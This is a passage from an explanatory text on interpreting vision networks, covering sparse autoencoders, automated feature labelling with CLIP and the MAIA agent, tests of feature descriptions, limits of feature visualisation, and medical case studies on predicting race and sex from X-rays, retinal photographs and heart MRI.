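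Splitting a heatmap by unit helps less if the units are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixed features first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's responses h from a small number of features, each with a strength $z_j$ and a direction $d_j$ of length 1:

$$
\min \; \Big\lVert h - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|
$$

The second term penalises using many features at once. In the earlier two-unit example, whiskers gave the responses (1, 0), a wheel rim (0, 1) and a leaf (1, 1). An autoencoder that had learned these three directions could tell the patterns apart when only one was present. But whiskers and a wheel rim together also give (1, 1). Before multiplying by λ, using both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while using the leaf feature alone adds about 1.41, so the autoencoder would activate the leaf feature. This is faithful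 in one sense, because it reproduces the network's own mistake, but "leaf" would misdescribe the photograph.

The features from an autoencoder have no names either. They can number in the thousands, which is one reason to automate the labelling.

### Labelling by vision-language models and agents

Models such as CLIP, which rate how well an image matches a phrase, let researchers label units without marking pixels by hand. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to rate every image in a collection against every phrase on a list, then labels each unit with the phrase whose ratings rise and fall with the unit's responses. If all the beaks in the collection are yellow, "beak" and "yellow" may fit almost equally well.

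Kuroki and Yamasaki found that one phrase can match several units and one unit can match several phrases. For a ResNet-50, the best match varied from image to image, and the highest-scoring pair wasn't always the most suitable. Their method represents each concept as a weighted sum of feature maps. On ResNet-50, an average of 15.4% of a concept's map lay inside the labelled area, compared with 14.6% for CLIP-Dissect. For parts of objects, the category closest to a beak, their method averaged only 6.7%.

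Other systems write their own phrases. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither a list of concepts nor labelled training data. In evaluations, its descriptions were chosen as the best for a unit more than twice as often as those of the strongest earlier method. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine its explanations iteratively.

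MAIA goes further by running experiments. It is an agent, meaning that a language model decides each step and writes code to carry it out. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label features from a sparse autoencoder. The agent's instructions list tools for viewing the real images that activate a feature most, generating new images from text, editing existing ones and measuring the feature's response to each. They also direct it to try one to three images or edits at a time and revise its hypothesis after seeing the results. After 25 rounds, the software prompts it to conclude with a description and a short label.

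This procedure could separate "yellow" from "curved" by generating a yellow cube and a grey banana. Cost and reliability have been problems. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 units of a ResNet-50, which cost about $65. The first attempt produced no description for about ten of the units. The paper also tried open models, which often failed to write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* had a shorter set of instructions for models that run on local computers.

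### What people call the same feature

Researchers usually judge automatic labels by their agreement with people, but people also disagree with each other. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, studied this on a large scale. They chose a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes because its features are easier to visualise. For each feature, participants saw the images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the response. Participants then described the feature in up to three words and again in up to fifteen.

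The study collected 5,971 answers from 312 people about 1,200 of these displays. More than 800 of the features had average ratings above the middle of the scale for both ease of description and people's confidence in their answers. People called the heatmaps the most useful view in 43% of the answers, the altered images in 18%, and both in 32%. Heatmaps help with naming by narrowing down the candidates. In one case, the top images didn't show whether a feature responded to sky, water or ground, and the heatmaps pointed to the ground.

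Descriptions of one feature from the hermit crab images included "hard shell", "creature body" and "video game". The first two could refer to the same thing at different levels of detail. "Video game" has little to do with either, and may describe the look of the altered images. Singla and colleagues list this feature among those that people found difficult.

Features that people found easy to describe didn't always get more consistent descriptions. For one such feature, from images of scuba divers, the short descriptions included "glowing faces", "monkey-like" and "tube or human". Singla and colleagues measured agreement by how similar the words' meanings were, and the short descriptions of this feature scored 0.0, compared with 0.17 for the hermit crab feature. The fifteen-word descriptions agreed more closely, scoring about 0.38 for both features. The study didn't check which description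 best predicted the feature's response.

Fourteen machine learning practitioners later each tried to describe two groups of images, and ten managed both. Some of the other four had to describe a feature that combined several things, such as sky and wires.

### Testing a description

A description should predict how a unit responds to images that played no part in writing it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) automates this for a model that handles both images and text. A language model describes a feature from up to five of the samples that activate it most. It then receives new samples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and decides which fit the description. The result is an F1 score, which is 1 if every decision is correct:

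$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}
$$

TP is the number of activating samples that fit the description, FN is the number of activating samples that don't, and FP is the number of non-activating samples that do. Adding heatmaps to the samples typically raised the score by about 0.2.

Random samples make the test easy to pass. Suppose a unit responds to yellow beaks and the description is "birds". With ten yellow-beaked birds and ten random photographs, one of which shows a bird, the score is 20/21 = 0.95. If the ten random photographs are replaced with photographs of dark-beaked birds, the score falls to 20/30 = 0.67. The second comparison shows that the description is too broad, but someone has to suspect that colour matters before choosing those photographs.

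Editing images tests one property at a time. Here are the predictions for a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird with a curved, glossy, yellow beak:

| Edit | If it responds to yellow | If it responds to the curve | If it responds to gloss | If it responds to any beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the beak grey | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Straighten the beak | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
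| Make the surface matt | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Remove the beak | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The last row is occlusion, which can't distinguish the four descriptions. The edits in the other rows can, provided each one changes only the intended property. A program that recolours the beak may also alter the lighting or leave faint traces, so making the same edit to another part of the picture provides a useful comparison.

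Even if a unit's name is accurate, the unit may not matter to the output. To find out, one has to repeat the edits and also record the class score, or switch the unit off. The MILAN researchers switched off units that responded to text in a classifier whose training images contained text that happened to predict the class. This made the classifier more accurate on test images with misleading text, which is good evidence that the units responded to text and that the classifier had relied on them.

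### Images synthesised for a unit

Another popular way to find out what a unit responds to is to synthesise an image, starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to make the unit's response as large as possible. If the result is full of feathers, people conclude that the unit detects feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisation, which synthesises images that strongly activate a unit, can fail badly. They added a small circuit to a network that made the method produce arbitrary images for its units, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed (from 69.1% to 68.7%). They also examined unaltered networks and found that synthesised images mostly activate different internal paths from photographs. A synthesised image may therefore reveal little about how a unit handles real pictures.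 They also proved that the method is reliable only for networks one already knows a lot about.

They conclude only that one shouldn't rely on such images alone. For Olah and colleagues' curve detectors, for example, several other kinds of evidence support the same description.

### Justifications written by a separate model

A sentence about a picture can sound like an explanation without describing the network. In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues built a system that wrote sentences to justify how bird photographs were classified. It learned from people's descriptions of birds, and its training favoured details typical of the predicted species. Such a system might write that a bird belongs to a species because it has a curved yellow beak. That description may well be true of both the bird and the species, but the classifier could have relied on the branch behind the bird.

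Current vision-language models write far more fluently, which makes the difference harder to notice. Someone can give such a model a photograph, a predicted class and a heatmap, and ask why the classifier chose that class. If the heatmap highlights the beak, the answer will probably mention the beak's colour or shape, because a knowledgeable person would make the same guess. Even a detailed answer adds no evidence about the classifier, because the class and the heatmap are the only information that came from it.

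MAIA also uses a language model to write its descriptions, but it can measure how a unit responds to images designed to test them. Its answer can still be wrong, for instance if it stops testing too early or never tests for the right property. Others can use its record of images and responses to check whether a grey beak, for example, lowered the unit's response.

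## Three medical cases: from a heatmap to a claim that can be tested

When a heatmap highlights a bird's beak, someone who knows birds can guess what the network found there. But some medical networks predict things that no doctor can see in the image, such as a patient's race from a chest X-ray or sex from a retinal photograph. A heatmap for such a prediction highlights places where experts know of no sign to look for, so researchers need further tests to describe what the network found.

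### Race in chest X-rays

In the preprint *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues showed that ordinary convolutional networks can accurately predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists generally assume that the image doesn't reveal it. The group published a revised version as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). They define race as what patients reported about themselves, and treat it as a social category, not a measure of ancestry.

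They measured success with the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random member of a group ($x^+$) than to a random person outside it ($x^-$):

$$
\text{AUC} = P\big(S(x^+) > S(x^-)\big)
$$

Suppose two Black patients get scores of 3 and 1 for "Black", and two non-Black patients get 2 and 0. The Black patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

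For Black patients, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays. It stayed at 0.955 or above when the researchers tested a network on a collection it had not trained on. They then checked whether known differences between the groups could explain this:

| Information available for predicting race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
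| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, toned down | 0.945 to 0.96 |

Diagnoses also seem an unlikely explanation because the AUC for Black patients was still 0.949 among X-rays with no recorded abnormality. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, but the result is a reason not to rule out disease entirely.

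Heatmaps didn't help, as five radiologists who examined Grad-CAM maps found no part of the body that was consistently highlighted. The researchers also covered the highlighted area of each X-ray with a rectangle and ran the same network again. The preprint's text gives an AUC above 0.86 after covering, but its table shows a fall from 0.94 to 0.79 for Black and White patients and from 0.93 to 0.88 for Asian patients. Gichoya and colleagues say only that it was at least 0.67. The highlighted areas therefore mattered somewhat, but much of the evidence lay elsewhere. Part of the fall may also come from the unfamiliar rectangles.

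Another experiment suggests why the maps had no pattern. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine equal parts and trained new networks with one part blacked out. Whichever part was missing, the AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. They also trained networks on a single part, enlarged to full size. Parts from the top row gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88, those from the middle row about 0.81, and those from the bottom row between 0.60 and 0.75. This resembles the two-pixel network, in which either pixel is enough on its own. If most parts of an X-ray carry nearly the same information, a heatmap without a clear pattern may correctly show where the evidence lies.

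Banerjee and colleagues also tried to narrow down what kind of pattern the networks used. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, leaving only sharp detail. The researchers trained and tested a new network on each filtered version of the X-rays.

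With low-pass filtering, the networks did well until the images were badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, they still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. The researchers also kept only a narrow band of waves, numbered here from coarse to fine. These are the results for White patients:

| Waves kept | 10–25 | 25–50 | 50–75 | 75–100 | 100–125 | 125–150 |
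|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Coarse and fine detail are each nearly sufficient for the predictions, so neither "texture" nor "shape" describes such evidence. Even X-rays reduced to 4 × 4 pixels gave an AUC of 0.63 for Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

### How the X-ray was taken

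Later researchers looked at how hospitals make the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that acquisition settings affect the prediction of race. Correcting for them also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of networks to miss disease more often in some groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite this work as showing that the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient, is a major contributor. The standard view is from back to front. Bedside X-rays, which staff take with a portable machine, are usually from front to back and are more common for sicker patients. If one group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view helps predict race.

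This explanation fits the earlier findings well, because a change of view affects the whole picture, but it probably isn't complete. Gichoya and colleagues also got good predictions from networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site, and their networks worked on images from other hospitals. A difference in settings could produce these results only if it ran in much the same direction everywhere.

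Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in the grey values rather than the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the study showed that a histogram is enough to identify race. A histogram counts how many pixels have each shade of grey and ignores where they are, so shuffling all the pixels of an X-ray would leave it unchanged. If a network relied on this kind of evidence, a heatmap would have no correct place to highlight. The evidence would have to be in the distribution of shades rather than their average, because Gichoya and colleagues found that average brightness predicted race no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50).

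How well networks predict race depends on the kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did not generalise well to other institutions. The study suggests that the networks inferred race from known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between the groups.

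It is also unclear how much a network learns about race when trained only to find disease. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues froze the weights of a disease network and trained a new final layer to predict race, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 with a similar procedure. They used only frontal views, one X-ray per patient and randomly altered training images, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping X-rays to the lungs, though the benefit is small. On data from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis. On data from the original source, it made no difference.

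The most useful words in this case, such as "view position", came from records of how hospitals took the pictures, not from a heatmap.

### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network that predicted a patient's sex from a retinal photograph with an AUC of 0.97. Their heatmaps often highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels, but didn't show how these differ between the sexes. Ilanchezian and colleagues later narrowed down the location with a BagNet, but this didn't show what the differences were either.

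Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used heatmaps only as a source of ideas. They first trained a VGG-16 network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, far below Poplin's result, which came from about 540 times as many images.

They then looked at Guided Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea (the centre of sharpest vision). The maps did this for both sexes, so they did not show what the difference might be. Their fine detail is also unreliable, because it comes from guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test. Feature visualisation produced more specific ideas. The researchers started from a real photograph and adjusted its pixels to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male"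 versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

From these pictures they formed two general ideas, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent optic disc. They turned these into 14 hypotheses about quantities they could measure, such as the number of vessel branches or the brightness of the ring around the disc. For the ring, for example, they marked the disc, drew a circle with 1.4 times its radius and averaged the grey values between the two edges. To compare photographs taken at different angles of view, they divided the area of the disc by the squared distance from the disc to the fovea:

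$$
\bar{A}_{\text{disc}} = \frac{A_{\text{disc}}}{d_{\text{disc–fovea}}^{\,2}}
$$

These measurements no longer involve the sex classifier. Anyone can repeat them, and they can turn out the wrong way.

### Nine hypotheses, then five

The first test used 100 new photographs, and Delavari and colleagues carried nine hypotheses forward. (Their table in fact shows ten significant differences, but they did not retest the tenth, which concerned vessels near the fovea.) They measured the nine quantities again on another 400 photographs and corrected for the number of tests, since some of several tests may succeed by chance. Five differences remained. The effect size below is the difference between the averages for men and women, divided by the standard deviation:

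| Difference | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 new images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel area in the upper outer quarter in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
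| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel area overall in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone around the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel area in the lower outer quarter in men | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

The retest was necessary. Optic disc size had looked like one of the strongest findings, and a report based on only the first 100 images would have presented it as a sex difference. All the effects shrank in the retest, as one would expect when researchers use a small sample to choose which differences to pursue.

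Even the confirmed differences are small. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. The five findings are also not independent, because branches, branching points and length all come from the same computer tracing of the vessels.

The researchers then taught the differences to people. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people without experience of retinal images saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose the man's eye in each pair. They then trained for about 15 minutes by reading descriptions of the differences, looking at examples and practising on 50 pairs with feedback. Finally, they repeated the test without feedback.

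| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Years of experience looking at retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with chick sexing, where novices also improved quickly once someone told them what to look for. The share of correct choices between two images is roughly comparable to an AUC, so the trained participants came close to the network that had inspired the descriptions. They still scored far below Poplin's network, so that network must use evidence that these descriptions leave out.

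The experiment had no group that practised with feedback but received no descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the words contributed. In the mammogram study by Raat and colleagues, feedback alone produced little improvement, even over many more images, which suggests that the words mattered. But the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

Delavari and colleagues showed that the ring around the optic disc is darker in men, but not that their network uses this difference. One could test this by darkening the ring in a photograph and checking whether the output for "male" rises. Sex differences can also be found without heatmaps. A study by Yamashita and colleagues, which Delavari and colleagues cite, compared about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge and classified 77.9% of eyes correctly with a combination of them. The study did not correct for the number of comparisons,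 so some of the individual differences it reported may be false.

### When the sequence stops at the heatmap

The same group later studied eyes with diabetic retinopathy in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). They selected 2,967 photographs so that men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Two versions of VGG-16 predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. This time the Guided Grad-CAM maps differed between the sexes, highlighting the macula (the area around the fovea) in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

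The researchers suggest that women with the disease may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men at higher risk of proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form in which abnormal new blood vessels grow. They say that the maps don't show which features or lesions the network used, and that the hypothesis needs further research.

It is at least as plausible that the maps reflect ordinary differences between men's and women's eyes. The BagNet of Ilanchezian and colleagues had shown a similar pattern in a study that wasn't about diabetic retinopathy, and the 2025 study had no healthy eyes from the same source for comparison. Counting lesions in the macula and around the outer vessels, separately for men and women, would test the medical hypothesis directly.

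### Fat and artefacts in heart MRI

Hospitals use networks to outline the chambers of the heart in MRI scans, and these networks can be less accurate for groups that are rare in the training data. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) investigated which differences between the images of Black and White people could cause this. They chose 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched for age and sex, from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict race from one slice of a scan. It was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network given only the experts' outlines of the heart was right 74.2% of the time, so most of the information about race was in the images rather than the outlines.

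Lee and colleagues inspected the Grad-CAM maps for all the test images. The brightest area was on the heart in only 6% of them. In 42% it was on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in 50% it was on image artefacts. The remaining 2% had no clear bright area.

They tested this location by changing the images and training new networks:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95.9% |
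| Heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

A network can therefore predict race without the heart, and can't predict it well from the heart alone. Because these tests involve retraining, they show where the information is but aren't direct evidence of what the first network used. Their results do agree with that network's heatmaps, though, and the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Grad-CAM was also precise enough for this question, because you don't need a bright area's exact borders to tell whether it lies on the heart or well outside it.

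The 55.4% may understate how much can be learned from the heart. The outlines alone gave 74.2%, even though a cropped image also contains the heart's shape. Perhaps the outlines helped because they also showed the heart's position in the full picture, information that cropping removes.

"Outside the heart" is only a location, and Lee and colleagues proposed body fat as the likely cause. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6, compared with 26.9). When the researchers matched the groups for body mass index as well as age, accuracy fell to 55.4%. This supports the idea that fat matters, but the figure is identical to the one for cropped images and is worth confirming. The artefacts may be part of the same explanation, because some are faint echoes of the skin and fat layers. Nobody measured the thickness of the fat or edited it in the images, so we don't know whether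 the network responded to its thickness, brightness or echoes.

The explanation for race prediction accounts for only part of the original problem. Training the outlining networks on cropped images narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and White participants but didn't close it. Matching for body mass index didn't remove the gap either.

For the X-rays, the heatmaps did not point to an explanation, and researchers found the explanations by studying how the images were made. For the retina, the heatmaps narrowed the search to a few structures, but the synthesised images suggested the direction of each difference, and researchers used measurements to determine which differences were real. In the heart study, cropping and blurring provided the strongest evidence. Researchers could have tried both without a heatmap, but the heatmaps gave them a reason to think about fat and artefacts.

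### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what a picture would look like if one property were different. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used such images to get from "where" to "what". They first train a classifier, then an image generator that learns to reproduce each image in a way that preserves the classifier's output. The generator has many internal settings, and each can alter one aspect of the picture. For each setting k, the method measures how much a small step changes the output:

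$$
\Delta_k = C\big(G(s + \delta_k e_k)\big) - C\big(G(s)\big)
$$

Here, s is the list of settings that reproduces the original image, G is the generator, C is the classifier's output for one class, and $\delta_k e_k$ is a change to setting k alone. The method keeps the settings that shift the output by more than 0.15 in the most images, and discards those that raise it in some images and lower it in others. Finally, doctors, engineers and social scientists look at the pairs of images and discuss what changed and why it might matter.

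Two results from photographs of the outside of the eye show the advantage of counterfactual images over a heatmap. Thicker eyeliner raised the output of a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin, and a paler eyelid margin raised the output of one that predicts high blood sugar. A heatmap might have highlighted the edge of the eyelid in both cases. The counterfactual images distinguish make-up, which probably reflects the patient's sex and age, from a possible sign of disease in the eyelid glands.

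Lang and colleagues also applied the method to race in chest X-rays. More visible bones raised the output for "Black", while a larger upper lung and higher collarbones lowered it. The panel noted that bone density can depend on environment and living conditions, and warned against reading the result as a biological difference between races. Visible bones can't be essential to such predictions in general, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks did nearly as well with bright areas toned down. Collarbones look higher in bedside X-rays, which again suggests that the effect comes from the X-ray view. The panel had expected the opposite effect because it thought bedside X-rays would be more common among Black patients, but in this dataset they were relatively more common among White patients.

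When the model predicted sex from retinal photographs, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised its output for "male". Earlier research had suggested the reverse, and the panel suspected that the result came from a peculiarity of the dataset. Delavari and colleagues' finding was about the vessels of the retina itself, so the two methods produced different hypotheses for the same task.

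Counterfactual images test the classifier more directly than a heatmap does, because the method runs the classifier on the changed picture. But as with any edited image, the classifier might be responding to an unintended change. Lang and colleagues stress that the method doesn't establish causes, and that testing a hypothesis may require further studies or measurements designed by hand. The method works best on standardised images such as X-rays and retinal photographs.

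In some cases the experts could see the change clearly in an animation but could not describe or explain it.
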